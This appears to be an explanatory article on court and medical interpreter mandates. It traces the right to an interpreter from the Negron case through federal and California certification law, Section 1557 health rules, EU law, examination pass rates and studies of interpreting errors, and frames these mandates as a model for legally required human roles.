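# Certified court interpreter mandates as a model for legally required human roles

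## What interpreter laws require and why they exist

Interpreter laws require courts, hospitals and other public bodies to provide someone who can interpret between English and another language. In the United States they mainly serve people with limited English proficiency (LEP), the legal term for people who do not speak English as their primary language and have limited ability to use it. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, put their number at more than 25.6 million. Many of these laws also specify what kind of person must interpret, and some require that person to have passed an examination. Interpreting is therefore an early example of a mandated human role, a task that the law requires a person, usually one with a credential, to perform or approve. Software can now attempt the same task, so these laws have become interesting to people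 outside the courts.

### The work and the credentials

Interpretation means turning speech or signing from one language into another as it happens, while translation applies to written text. Lawyers often don't distinguish between the two, and older court opinions use "translator" for the person interpreting for a witness.

Interpreters work in several modes. In consecutive interpretation, the speaker stops after a sentence or two and the interpreter repeats what was said in the other language. In simultaneous interpretation, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking. In summary interpretation, the interpreter gives only the gist. California expects its court interpreters to master the first two, along with sight translation (reading a document aloud in the other language), according to the Judicial Council of California's *Court Interpreters Program* (2024).

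Courts in the 1970s generally used consecutive interpretation for witnesses and simultaneous interpretation for a defendant sitting beside counsel, according to *Use Of Interpreters For Language-Disabled Persons* (1977), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Consecutive interpretation takes longer because the interpreter waits for the speaker to pause. In simultaneous interpretation, two people speak at once, and some officials told GAO that this confused everybody.

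A certified interpreter has passed the examination that a court system or certifying body sets for a given language. A qualified interpreter meets a legal standard of skill and ethics, with or without an examination, and that standard varies from law to law. Federal courts have developed certification examinations only for Spanish, Navajo and Haitian Creole. For any other language, the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *Summary of Act Requirements* describes two classes. "Professionally qualified" interpreters have, for example, passed a State Department or United Nations test. "Language skilled" interpreters have satisfied the court that they can do the job. The federal regulations give no guidance on how a judge who doesn't speak the language should decide that, according to Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, a lawyers' handbook.

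In health care, the federal rule that Youdelman and de Kervor describe defines a qualified interpreter as someone who is proficient in both languages, interprets accurately and impartially, and follows accepted ethical principles. The definition doesn't specify an exam. California uses the term "registered" for court interpreters in languages that have no certification test. They pass a written exam and oral proficiency tests, but the oral tests measure whether a person can communicate in a language, not whether they can interpret. So calling a court interpreter "qualified" can give quite different levels of assurance.

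### The trial of Rogelio Negron

On August 10, 1966, a drunken quarrel between two housemates in Riverhead, New York, ended with one of them, Juan DelValle, stabbed to death. Police arrested the other, Rogelio Nieves Negron, a 23-year-old potato packer from Puerto Rico with a sixth-grade education. Negron spoke no English, and his court-appointed lawyer spoke no Spanish. His trial led to the leading American decision on the right to an interpreter, *United States ex rel. Negron v. New York* (1970), by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

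The interpreter at the trial, Elizabeth Maggipinto, worked for the prosecution. She interpreted the testimony of Negron and two Spanish-speaking witnesses into English for the judge and jury. The state's other twelve witnesses testified in English, and she interpreted none of it for Negron as they spoke. Twice during the four-day trial, she met with him and his lawyer during a recess for ten to twenty minutes and summarized what the witnesses had said. Otherwise she went home and waited for a call. One witness who testified in English, an investigator who also spoke Spanish, told the jury that Negron had confessed to killing DelValle over an insult. Negron denied saying this. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder, and he was sentenced to twenty years to life.

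Judge Irving Kaufman's opinion begins with the Sixth Amendment right to confront adverse witnesses. A lawyer can't cross-examine well if the client doesn't understand the witness and so can't point out what is false. The court also had a larger concern, which was that a state may not ordinarily try a defendant who is absent, or one whose mental condition keeps him from consulting his lawyer with reasonable understanding. Negron was in the room, but for most of the trial he was little better off than such a defendant. The court reasoned that his language disability was as debilitating as a mental disease and much easier to cure. However astute the summaries were, they came too late and contained too little detail for him to respond to particular testimony.

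New York argued that Negron had given up any such right by never asking for it. The court replied that a person can waive only a right he knows he has. Negron had testified that he wanted to follow the trial but did not know that anyone had to explain it to him. The court therefore placed the duty on the judge. A judge who is on notice of a defendant's severe language difficulty must make clear to him that he has a right to a competent translator throughout the trial, at state expense if need be.

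I think most readers would find the reasoning persuasive, but the decision binds courts only within one federal circuit. The First Circuit soon spoke of a right too, in *United States v. Carrion* (1974), for indigent defendants who have obvious difficulty with English. The United States Supreme Court has never directly ruled on the question, according to the Alaska Court System's material on interpreter issues. The earlier opinion also requires a "competent" translator without explaining how a judge would recognize one. Nobody in that case questioned Maggipinto's ability, because the problem was that she wasn't interpreting for the defendant.

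### From a right to an examination

Interpreters' competence became the issue in the following years, as Congress considered whether to legislate. The Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy body, told Congress in 1974 that a new law was unnecessary. GAO investigators then interviewed about 300 judges, lawyers, interpreters and others in ten cities. Federal courts in eight of the cities and state courts in seven had no minimum standards for choosing an interpreter. A county judge in Houston remembered a case in which an Iranian defendant's interpreter was a college student who could hardly speak English.

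The stories about errors are more troubling because the errors were discovered by chance. In a San Francisco assault case, a witness said in Chinese that a teenager had taken out a knife, opened it and stuck it in his ribs. The interpreter told the court that the teenager had taken out the knife and showed it. The error was noticed because the judge happened to know Chinese. In a Texas case, a bilingual law clerk found several mistakes in the interpretation of a defendant's plea while reviewing an appeal on other grounds. Official transcripts recorded only the English, so there was normally no record of the original words to check.

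This evidence came from interviews, and GAO's auditors said they lacked the data to tell whether a serious problem existed. They made no formal recommendations. Most officials thought the service adequate, and 34 of the 40 people interviewed in Los Angeles and San Diego called its quality generally good. I wouldn't put much weight on those opinions, because many courts judged an interpreter by whether the conversation seemed to flow, which it can do even when the interpretation is wrong. Opponents of certification had better arguments. They expected that standards would be too high, tests would cost too much, and trials would be delayed by a shortage of certified interpreters.

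Ten states already required courts to choose interpreters for deaf people from lists of qualified interpreters kept by courts or registries for the deaf. Georgia's statute called for an interpreter certified by a registry or, if none was available, someone whose qualifications the court had otherwise established. Congress's *Court Interpreters Act* (1978) applied much the same structure to spoken languages in the federal courts. It required the director of the courts' Administrative Office to certify interpreters. In criminal cases and in civil cases started by the government, judges had to use a certified interpreter when one was "reasonably available" and an "otherwise competent" one when not.

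The Act still allowed summaries like those Negron received at his trial. Consecutive interpretation was the default, but a judge could authorize summaries if all interested parties approved. Congress removed the summary option in 1988, according to a chronology in the interpreters' journal, Proteus (2009). The same amendments created the "otherwise qualified" category that federal courts still use.

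California acted at the same time, and a 1978 law made it the first state to require certification. Its voters had added a right to an interpreter in criminal proceedings to the state constitution in 1974. According to the California Legislature's *Government Code section 68560*, the 1978 law grew out of a language survey that lawmakers requested in 1973 and detailed reports that followed in 1976 and 1977. California gave its first examinations in 1979, in eight languages, a year before the first federal examination in Spanish.

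Nancy Festinger, a New York interpreter, recalled in *Proteus* that she got her first court job after a ten-minute conversation and was told to turn up the next day. After she passed the federal examination in 1982, her daily rate rose from $55 to $175.

New Jersey began testing interpreters in Spanish in 1987 and Washington in six languages in 1989, but only a handful of states had certification programs in the early 1990s. Examinations are expensive to write, and a small state may need only a few interpreters in any one language. In 1995 New Jersey, Minnesota and Oregon began sharing tests and training, according to the Maryland Courts' *History of the Court Interpreter Program*. More than forty states had joined them by 2013 (Abel, *Language Access in the Federal Courts*, 2013). Many states had modeled their programs on the federal one, but Abel found the shared tests available in at least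 sixteen languages, while the federal courts were by then certifying interpreters only in Spanish.

### The civil rights route

The right Negron won applies to criminal trials, so it doesn't help a patient in a clinic or a tenant facing eviction. Their claims to an interpreter rest mostly on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination on the basis of race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money.

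Title VI does not mention language. The Supreme Court applied it to language in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), a case about 1,800 or so students of Chinese ancestry in San Francisco's public schools who spoke no English and received no extra help learning it. The Court held that the school district had violated Title VI and the federal regulations under it, because giving these students the same teachers and textbooks as everyone else was not equal treatment when they could not understand the lessons. The same reasoning extends easily to a hospital or courthouse that takes federal funds.

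Title VI also led to interpreter exams. According to the American Translators Association, the 1991 settlement of a Title VI class action in Washington State produced a certification test for social services interpreters, and a medical test followed in 1995.

President Clinton's Executive Order 13166, issued in August 2000, required federal agencies to make the activities they ran or funded accessible to people with limited English. Using Title VI, the Justice Department sent letters warning state courts to provide free interpreters in all types of cases, and Abel counted follow-up investigations in at least seven states. After the department found North Carolina in violation in 2012, the state stopped charging for interpreters and began phasing them in across civil cases. Congress had not required federal courts to do as much, and most still supplied no interpreter in civil cases between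 private parties.

In health care, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) extended the duty to federally run health programs and insurance marketplaces. The Department of Health and Human Services' 2024 regulations require qualified interpreters and, for critical text, a qualified human translator to review machine translations.

### What the 2025 order changed

On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked Executive Order 13166. The order, *Designating English as the Official Language of The United States* (White House, 2025), expressly does not require any agency to change its services. Forum Together's *Explainer English as the Official Language* (2025) calls the order's legal impact rather limited because an executive order also can't repeal a statute.

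Most of the duties therefore remain. The constitutional right to an interpreter in criminal trials is unchanged, as are the Court Interpreters Act, state laws such as California's, Title VI, and Section 1557 with its regulations. The president no longer instructs agencies to plan for language access or to press the organizations they fund to provide it.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private people can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Courts and clinics that fail to hire interpreters are usually saving money or not thinking about it, and intent is hard to prove. The ruling left unintentional discrimination to federal agencies, so the duty to provide interpreters depends largely on how much they enforce it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on unintentional discrimination from its own Title VI regulations, which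 it had used to put pressure on state courts. The health department's separate regulations still covered both intentional and unintentional discrimination when Youdelman and de Kervor updated their guide that month.

### Four questions for judging a mandate

A legal duty can be valid and still achieve little. Accountability here means that an identifiable person or body could have prevented an error, must answer for it and bears some consequence. A requirement is a formality if someone can meet it on paper without changing the outcome or making anyone answerable. Four questions help to tell whether a mandate has produced accountability or a formality.

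1. Is competence tested? The federal courts in eight of GAO's ten cities had no standard at all. A modern court may have a demanding examination for Spanish and only a judge's impression for a rarer language.
2. Is the competent person really there? Negron's trial had an interpreter who, for all anyone showed, was good at her job. She was at home for much of it.
3. Can errors be found? The San Francisco mistake surfaced because of who the judge happened to be. As first enacted, the Court Interpreters Act required no recording of the original-language testimony, so even a certified interpreter's errors could vanish.
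4. Does anyone who could have prevented the error bear a cost? When Negron won, New York had to retry him or let him go. The judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer had all known that he couldn't follow his own trial, and the decision imposed no penalty on any of them.

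## Deciding when a human interpreter is required

In federal courts, a judge decides whether a person needs an interpreter and who is qualified to interpret. For three languages, the judge can rely on a certification examination. In hospitals, the provider makes both decisions, and no examination is required.

### Federal courts

The Court Interpreters Act, now 28 U.S.C. 1827 (*Interpreters in courts of the United States*), covers criminal and civil cases that the government starts in a federal district court, from the grand jury and pretrial hearings onward. It also covers a prisoner's petition, in the name of the United States, for review of his detention. Negron's case reached the federal courts that way, which explains the "United States ex rel." in its title.

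The main duty to provide an interpreter does not cover lawsuits between private parties in the same courthouse. A person who asks for an interpreter in one of these cases gets one "where possible" and must pay for it, in advance if the judge requires. Deaf people have broader access because a judge may appoint a sign language interpreter in any proceeding. The statute does not cover deportation hearings, because immigration courts are part of the Justice Department.

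The judge decides whether someone needs an interpreter, either at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. No judge sits with a grand jury, so the federal prosecutor decides there. The person must speak only or mainly a language other than English, and this must interfere with following the proceedings, talking with counsel or the judge, or giving testimony. The second part is harder to judge because someone who has worked in English for years may chat easily with the bailiff but still struggle to follow an expert witness.

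Section 1827 doesn't specify how a judge should determine whether someone needs an interpreter. The California Rules of Court give more guidance in *Procedures for determining the need for an interpreter and a preappearance interview*. The judge should avoid yes-or-no questions, since a person can answer "yes" to "Do you understand?" without understanding. Suggested questions include "What have you eaten today?" and questions about what the case is about and what the court does. The judge then states a conclusion on the record, and staff mark the file so that an interpreter comes to the next hearing if needed.

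Once a federal judge finds that an interpreter is needed, the court may use an "otherwise qualified" interpreter only when no certified one is "reasonably available". That exception covers every language without a federal certification examination, so courts ordinarily rely on it for all but three languages.

According to the *Interpreters* page of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, an interpreter can become "professionally qualified" through the State Department or United Nations, or through an association that requires 50 hours of conference work and three sponsors who have watched the applicant interpret. This category covers only languages that have no federal examination. Spanish has one, so the next step down from a certified Spanish interpreter is a "language skilled" one, whose ability the court has judged itself.

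The judge also decides what "reasonably available" means, since the statute doesn't define it. The statute sets no distance to search or time to wait, and it doesn't require the judge to put the reasons on the record. A judge with a jury waiting can easily conclude that nobody is available. The main outside check is a required periodic report by the director of the courts' Administrative Office on the use and performance of both kinds of interpreter.

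The clerk of court finds the interpreters, except that the U.S. attorney finds those for government witnesses. A trial can therefore still have an interpreter working for the prosecution, as Negron's did. Unlike Negron, the defendant now gets simultaneous interpretation of the whole proceeding. Witnesses get consecutive interpretation, and a judge who wants to change either mode must first hold a hearing on the record.

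The judge must dismiss an interpreter who can't communicate effectively with the people in the courtroom. Since 1988 a party has also been able to request a sound recording. The judge decides whether to order one based on the interpreter's qualifications and experience, whether a certification exists in the language, and the length and complexity of the case. In grand jury proceedings, the judge must order a recording if the accused requests it. At trial, though, a party has to suspect a problem with the interpreting early enough to request a recording.

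A defendant can waive the interpreter, wholly or in part, but only expressly, on the record, and after a chance to consult his lawyer. The judge must first explain the consequences through an interpreter, certified if one is reasonably available, and must then approve the waiver. Because the court has to find an interpreter before anyone can decline one, waivers do little to help with a shortage. A defendant who waives may still choose an uncertified interpreter, and public money covers the fees. Witnesses can't waive, presumably because the judge and jury need their testimony in English. A defendant who fails to object to bad interpretation hasn't waived anything under this procedure, though his silence can hurt him on appeal.

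Some state courts protect this choice less well. Massachusetts Appleseed's *Justice Disrupted* (2025) found that court users with limited English in the state were often told their hearing would be delayed unless they gave up the interpreter. Someone who has taken an unpaid day off work may well agree. That person has waived a right on paper, but did so because of the court's own scheduling problem.

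Section 1827 has one more limit. Its implementation depends on Congress appropriating the money.

### Hospitals and clinics

The equivalent rule for health care is 45 CFR 92.201 (*Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, eCFR), which was still in force in July 2026. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and covers virtually every provider that takes federal money. Youdelman, Morcelle and colleagues (2024) explain in *Questions and Answers on the 2024 Final Rule Addressing Nondiscrimination Protections* that if one part of a hospital system receives federal money, the rule covers the whole system, so a grant for electronic medical records extends it to the outpatient clinics and labs.

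A provider must take reasonable steps to give each patient with limited English "meaningful access", and the duty extends to companions, such as the parent of a sick child. When this requires interpretation, the provider must offer a qualified interpreter, free of charge and in good time. It must use a qualified translator for written material.

The full wording in the eCFR's *Definitions* goes beyond general proficiency, impartiality and ethics. The interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency, command any specialized vocabulary, and interpret without omitting or adding anything or changing the speaker's tone. This is a high standard of skill, but a hospital can meet it with someone who has never taken an interpreting exam. A certified interpreter can also fail to meet it if they can't handle the vocabulary of a cancer clinic.

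The definition doesn't specify who the interpreter must demonstrate proficiency to, so in practice the hospital or the agency it hires has to judge. A letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), warned providers that a person's own claim to be fluent isn't sufficient. That warning doesn't settle what counts as good evidence.

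A decent argument for the skill standard is that it applies to every language, whereas a certification rule would be useless for the many languages that have no examination. The drawback is that the organization paying for interpreters also decides whether they are good enough. The federal civil rights office can disagree, but only after a case comes to its attention. In its review, the office must give substantial weight to how important the conversation was to the patient. It also considers how effective the provider's written procedures are, which gives hospitals a reason to write good ones and perhaps to rely on having written them.

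The rule is much more specific about who may not interpret. A provider can't require patients to bring an interpreter or pay for one. It can't rely on bilingual employees unless they qualify as interpreters, translators, or bilingual staff who speak directly with patients. A receptionist who grew up speaking Vietnamese doesn't qualify on that basis alone. Bilingual staff must show their employer that they know the necessary vocabulary in both languages, and talking to patients must be part of their assigned job.

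Deciding whether a relative or friend may interpret is hard because patients often prefer them. In an emergency that threatens someone's safety, an unqualified adult may interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms or supplements what was said. Otherwise, the patient must ask for that person to interpret, in private and with a qualified interpreter present. The person must agree, the provider must document the arrangement, and relying on that person must be appropriate in the circumstances. Children may interpret only in the emergency case, even if the patient asks for them.

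Patients can refuse any of these services, and unlike in federal court, no judge has to approve the refusal. But a patient's refusal of the hospital's interpreter doesn't allow the hospital to rely on her husband instead. She must still say in private, with a qualified interpreter present, that she wants him to interpret.

### California's certification duty

California's courts have a stricter rule than federal courts. *Government Code section 68561*, on Public.law, requires anyone who interprets in a court proceeding in a "designated" language, one that the Judicial Council has selected for certification, to be certified in it. The rule also covers cases that the government didn't bring. The judge must have the interpreter's name and certification number put on the record, along with a statement that the court has checked the interpreter's badge or other identification.

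A court can depart from the certification requirement for good cause, under the procedure in *Rule 2.893. Appointment of interpreters in court proceedings*. If a diligent search for a certified or registered interpreter fails, a judge may appoint a provisional interpreter, an uncertified person whom a judge has found able to interpret. The finding lasts a year, but the judge in each proceeding must still make the appointment. The record must show that no certified or registered interpreter was available, that a form attesting to this is on file for that date, and whether either side objected. A provisional interpreter may work no more than 45 court days a year in Spanish, or 75 in another language, unless a judge finds it necessary to exceed the limit.

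Federal judges have no comparable paperwork to complete. Paperwork can become a formality too, and much depends on what counts as a diligent search. The Judicial Council of California's *Court Interpreters* (2024) proposed new forms that would let court staff certify that nobody was available if the search had failed, the language had no recognized exam, or staff had less than one court day to look. The last ground is understandable, but it lets a court create its own exception by booking late.

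The 2025 version of the rule also changed what a provisional interpreter must do to keep working. The old version, which appears in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2024), required interpreters to pass the written exam by their third six-month period, with waivers for languages that had few interpreters. From the third year on, they now need only show that they have taken ethics training and attempted a qualifying exam twice in the past two years. A judge can excuse them from this for good cause. The limits on working days are new, but an interpreter who repeatedly fails the exam can continue working.

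A judge can also use an interpreter without provisional status for a single brief, routine matter, such as postponing a hearing, if the person who needs the interpreter has learned of the right to a better-qualified one and waived that right.

### Who gets an interpreter in a civil case

The certification duty applies to whoever interprets in court. It doesn't guarantee that a civil litigant will get an interpreter at all. That depends partly on money, and Evidence Code section 756, in Justia's *2025 California Code* (2025), tells courts how to ration interpreters when the state hasn't appropriated enough for everyone:

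1. domestic violence, family cases involving a protective order, and physical abuse or neglect of elderly or dependent adults;
2. evictions;
3. termination of parental rights;
4. guardianship and conservatorship;
5. disputes over sole custody or visitation;
6. other harassment and elder abuse cases;
7. other family cases;
8. all other civil cases.

From the third group down, people too poor to pay court fees get preference. A court may take a case out of order if it has already paid for an interpreter who would otherwise be idle. The parties pay no fee for the interpreter.

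The list at least makes the rationing public and puts people's safety and homes first, but some litigants may still go without a court-provided interpreter. The Nevada County Superior Court, in northern California, warns litigants that it can't always provide or pay for an interpreter in every language or every civil case. Section 756 also leaves intact any right to an interpreter under other laws, and the Justice Department had read Title VI to require state courts to provide one in every type of case. A court that follows the list could therefore still be violating federal law.

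### How many states have a rule

The figures people usually cite come from *Language Access in State Courts* (Abel, July 2009), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. It covered the 35 states with the highest proportions of people with limited English, according to the center's announcement, *People Forced to Appear in Court Without Interpreters, Violating Federal Law* (2009). Of these states, 46% didn't require interpreters in all civil cases, 80% didn't guarantee that the court would pay for them, and 37% didn't require credentialed interpreters even when they were available. Around 2024, an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, repeated the percentages without giving their date.

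The National Center for Access to Justice, a research group that scores state courts on their written policies, has newer counts. According to its *Language Access* index, 42 states certify interpreters, 37 require certified interpreters where available, and 28 forbid charging for them. These counts are probably from 2020, the year that Pew Charitable Trusts' *How to Make Courts Accessible to Users With Disabilities* (2024) gives for another count in the index.

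Things have improved since 2009, when only about 7 of the 35 states guaranteed that the court would pay. The two studies used different samples and questions, so the difference between their percentages doesn't measure the improvement. An older edition of the index, apparently from 2016, is a closer comparison. In that edition, NCAJ found that 32 states required certified interpreters where available. It found the requirement in 24 states for domestic violence cases, 22 for landlord and tenant disputes and 17 for debt collection.

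All of these figures count policies, and a state can have a good policy but still lack interpreters in its courtrooms. In the Law360 article *Non-English Speakers Find Justice Can Be Lost In Translation*, James Gamble, who directed the index, said that one can't generalize even within a state, since a court in Brooklyn and one in Lake Placid will do different things.

### Europe

The European Union's Directive 2010/64/EU protects suspects earlier than the American statute, Section 1827, which starts with proceedings in court. The directive gives suspects who don't understand the language a free interpreter from police questioning onward, and for meetings with a lawyer connected with questioning or hearings. Suspects must be able to challenge a decision that they don't need an interpreter and to complain about the quality of the one they get. The directive doesn't cover civil cases, and it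 binds every member state except Denmark.

The directive requires interpretation good enough to keep the proceedings fair, but it sets no examination for interpreters. Governments must only "endeavour" to set up registers of independent, appropriately qualified interpreters. In a 2021 case from Hungary, which had no such register, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments must take specific measures to ensure adequate quality. It also held that a court may not try someone in his absence if it can't establish whether the interpretation properly informed him of the accusation. A European court can therefore examine the quality of the interpretation without asking whether the interpreter held a particular credential, provided that someone kept an adequate record.

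In England and Wales, the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a free interpreter to a criminal defendant who can't understand the language used in court, but no statute requires the interpreter to hold a particular certificate. Since 2012 the Ministry of Justice has bought most court interpreting from private companies, and its contracts set the qualifications for different kinds of work. Membership of the independent National Register of Public Service Interpreters is voluntary. The ministry can tighten its requirements faster than a legislature could amend a statute, but it can also loosen them with less public debate. American federal judges choose between certified and uncertified interpreters, but judges in England and Wales don't, so much of the decision about quality is made before a case begins.

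### Three people who need an interpreter

The first example is a Spanish-speaking defendant in a federal drug trial. Section 1827 applies because the government started the case. His lawyer asks for an interpreter, and the judge finds that the defendant can't follow testimony in English. Federal certification exists in Spanish, so the clerk has to find a certified interpreter, who interprets everything for him simultaneously. If that interpreter falls ill on the third day, the judge may decide that no other certified interpreter is reasonably available and continue with a language-skilled one. The defense should then ask for a sound recording, since the interpreter's qualifications are one of the statutory factors in granting it. If the defendant would rather go on without an interpreter than wait, the judge must first explain the consequences to him through an interpreter.

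The next example is a Cantonese-speaking tenant facing eviction in a California state court. Cantonese is a designated language, so an interpreter at her hearing must be certified unless the judge finds good cause. Evictions are second on the priority list for interpreters, so she will probably get one unless domestic violence hearings have used up the money or the interpreters. If staff can't find anyone certified, the judge can appoint a provisional interpreter but must put the required findings on the record. The quicker procedure for brief, routine matters might cover a postponement, but it shouldn't cover the trial.

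Her position changes if she testifies, because Public.law's *Evidence Code section 752* requires an interpreter for any witness the court can't understand directly in English and has no priority list. A court short of money could therefore have to provide an interpreter for her own testimony but leave her without one during the landlord's. Negron was in much the same position in 1966. Outside California, whether she gets an interpreter depends on the state, and in the older index more than half the states had no rule requiring a certified interpreter for her kind of case.

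The third is a woman leaving a hospital after heart surgery who speaks Dari, one of the main languages of Afghanistan. A nurse has to explain five new medications and the symptoms she should come back for. The hospital takes Medicare, so it must offer her a qualified interpreter at no charge, whether or not a certification exam exists in Dari. A phone interpreter is enough if the sound is clear and the staff know how to use the equipment.

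A patient who speaks Dari is being discharged with instructions about heart drugs. Her 14-year-old son speaks perfect English, but he can't interpret, even if the nurse is in a hurry, because a discharge isn't an emergency. Her adult daughter can interpret only if the patient has asked for her in private, through a qualified interpreter, and the arrangement makes sense for this kind of instruction. Whoever interprets the conversation, the written instructions in Dari need a qualified translator. The patient also has the right to decline the interpreter, and the rule doesn't require anyone to check what she understood.

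## Testing, certifying and disciplining interpreters

A judge who speaks only English can't tell a good Punjabi interpreter from one who only sounds confident. Certification addresses this by having people who know both languages test interpreters beforehand. Because the judge has to trust the test, it matters what examiners ask candidates to do and what happens to interpreters who pass but later perform badly.

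### The federal examination

The federal courts test candidates in two phases. A 2017 copy of the courts' page on the *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination* describes the written phase as a multiple-choice screening test of English and Spanish. Candidates receive a separate grade for each language, and anyone who fails either must retake the whole written exam, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. Those who pass can register for the oral phase.

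The oral phase is much closer to the job. Candidates perform sight translation in both directions, interpret a witness's questions and answers consecutively, and interpret simultaneously while a recorded speaker keeps talking. Examiners mark "scoring units", which are words and phrases that test writers have put in the scripts, such as a number, a legal term or a piece of slang. Candidates lose the point for any unit they fail to convey. The San Francisco interpreter who left out that the knife went into the witness's ribs would have lost points for that omission. The pass mark has long been 80%, and candidates get one cumulative grade, so strong consecutive interpretation can make up for weaker simultaneous interpretation.

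The U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2024) defines the examination as "criterion-referenced", meaning that examiners compare each candidate with a fixed standard, so a candidate's result does not depend on how others perform.

By 2017 the federal courts had stopped offering the test in Navajo and Haitian Creole, leaving only Spanish, so a new Haitian Creole interpreter today has no federal exam to take. The courts used to hold the written and oral phases in alternate years. In 2025 they held both to increase the number of certified Spanish interpreters, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Exam (Information)* (2025). They will hold both again in 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreters*.

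For other languages, a judge may have to rely on a United Nations or State Department test, and much of the work those tests qualify people for is conference interpreting. The *Guide* notes that conference interpreters, unlike court interpreters, often adjust a speech. If a witness rambles and contradicts himself in Tagalog, the English interpretation should do the same, because the jury is deciding whether to believe him.

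### State examinations

Most states use examinations from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that serves state court systems. California adopted them in 2010 after a consultant found them equivalent in structure and difficulty to the state's own. A staff report in the *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2026) of the Court Interpreters Advisory Panel, which advises California's Judicial Council, describes the current tests. Candidates must first score 80% on a written examination in English. The oral examination, available in 12 languages, has four sections: sight translation into English, sight translation out of English, consecutive interpreting and simultaneous interpreting. Candidates must score at least 70 on every section in a single sitting.

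California's pass mark is lower than the federal one, but candidates must pass every section. A candidate who scores 95 in consecutive and 65 in simultaneous fails. This makes sense because a defendant can't follow his own trial if his interpreter is weak in simultaneous, however well she interprets for the witnesses.

Ohio uses the same 80% and 70% marks but requires more of candidates. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Amendments to the Rules of Superintendence for the Courts of Ohio* (2025), a draft of new interpreter rules, required an orientation and then, between the written and oral examinations, a course in the three modes of interpreting. Interpreters on the state's roster must also complete 24 hours of continuing education every two years, six of them on ethics, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Continuing Interpreter Education Requirements*. They can meet this requirement without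 showing that they still interpret well, and they don't normally have to retake the examination.

A rule can also remain in force after the examination it requires is discontinued. The Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf, which certifies sign language interpreters, stopped offering its legal specialist certificate in 2016. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Court Interpreter Credentialing Process* still said that interpreters needed that certificate to be listed on the roster as sign language interpreters, although the roster also shows other sign language credentials. California has responded to the certificate's end by accepting a Texas court certification as well.

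### Medical certification

Two private bodies, the Certification Commission for Healthcare Interpreters (CCHI) and the National Board of Certification for Medical Interpreters (NBCMI), offer hospital interpreters a voluntary certificate. Both require at least 40 hours of training before candidates can take a written knowledge test and an oral interpreting test. CCHI scores range from 300 to 600, with 450 needed to pass, so they can't be compared directly with the courts' percentages.

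The oral tests cover only a few languages. CCHI developed them in Spanish, Arabic and Mandarin, and NBCMI in Spanish, Mandarin, Cantonese, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese. Interpreters in other languages can earn a more basic credential by passing a written English exam on subjects such as ethics and medical terms. A hospital that hires someone with this credential for its Somali patients knows that she understands the interpreter's role, but it still has to find out whether she can interpret into Somali.

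### What pass rates show

Few candidates pass California's oral examination:

| Year | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 322 | 31 | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 403 | 32 | 7.9% |
| 2025 | 472 | 39 | 8.3% |
| 2026 (to July) | 201 | 9 | 4.5% |

A study of the state's interpreter workforce, in the Court Interpreters Advisory Panel's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), gave a higher average pass rate of 11.5%. The panel's slides compare this with the 55.9% of candidates who passed the state bar examination in February 2025. The comparison exaggerates how hard the interpreters' test is, because most people who take the bar have spent three years in law school, while anyone who passes a written test in English can try the interpreters' oral test. The February 2025 bar was also a poor choice for comparison, because software failures disrupted it and the California Supreme Court then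 approved an unusually low passing score. Only about a third of candidates had passed the previous February.

A low pass rate does not show whether a test's standard is right. A rate of 8% could come from an unreasonably hard test or from a reasonable test that attracts many unprepared people. California's panel has proposed that candidates pass a spoken proficiency test before attempting the oral examination. This would probably raise the pass rate by screening out the weakest candidates, but it would not change how skilled the certified interpreters are.

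Among 698 people who took the examination between 2023 and 2025 and did not pass every section in one sitting, 34% passed sight translation, 30% passed consecutive interpretation and 12% passed simultaneous interpretation. Many candidates are therefore reasonably competent at part of the job, and training in simultaneous interpretation would probably help them most.

California offers training to "near-passers", people who narrowly failed the examination. Of the 44 who took both the training and the examination in 2025, 19 (43%) eventually passed, compared with 29% and 28% in the two years before. The workforce study put the average at 21%. These rates are well above 8%, but the panel's staff had no comparison group, and people who almost passed last time are more likely than others to pass next time even without a course.

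### Whether testing and training reduce errors

The best evidence on interpreting errors comes from medicine, because researchers could record both languages. *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (Flores et al., 2003) reports on 13 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to a hospital clinic. Hospital interpreters worked at six visits. At the other seven, the interpreter was a nurse, a social worker or, once, the patient's 11-year-old sibling. The researchers counted 396 errors, about 31 a visit, and judged that 63% could have affected the child's care. One interpreter told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears, and another left out questions about drug allergies.

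Hospital interpreters also made many errors, but 53% of these were potentially harmful, compared with 77% for the untrained interpreters. The figures come from 13 visits, so one very bad interpreter could change them a lot.

In a larger 2012 study, Flores and colleagues analyzed 57 visits to two pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had professional interpreters, 27 had untrained ones and 10 had none. The share of errors that could have harmed the patient was 12% with professionals, 22% with untrained interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. On this measure, using an untrained relative or employee was no better than having no interpreter.

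Among the professional interpreters, those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors a visit, compared with 33 for those with less. Only 2% of the better-trained group's errors were potentially harmful, compared with 12% of the less-trained group's. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of four potentially harmful errors in a typical visit with a less-trained professional and well under one with a better-trained professional. Years of experience made no significant difference. If 100 hours is anywhere near the right threshold, the 40 hours that CCHI and NBCMI require is too little.

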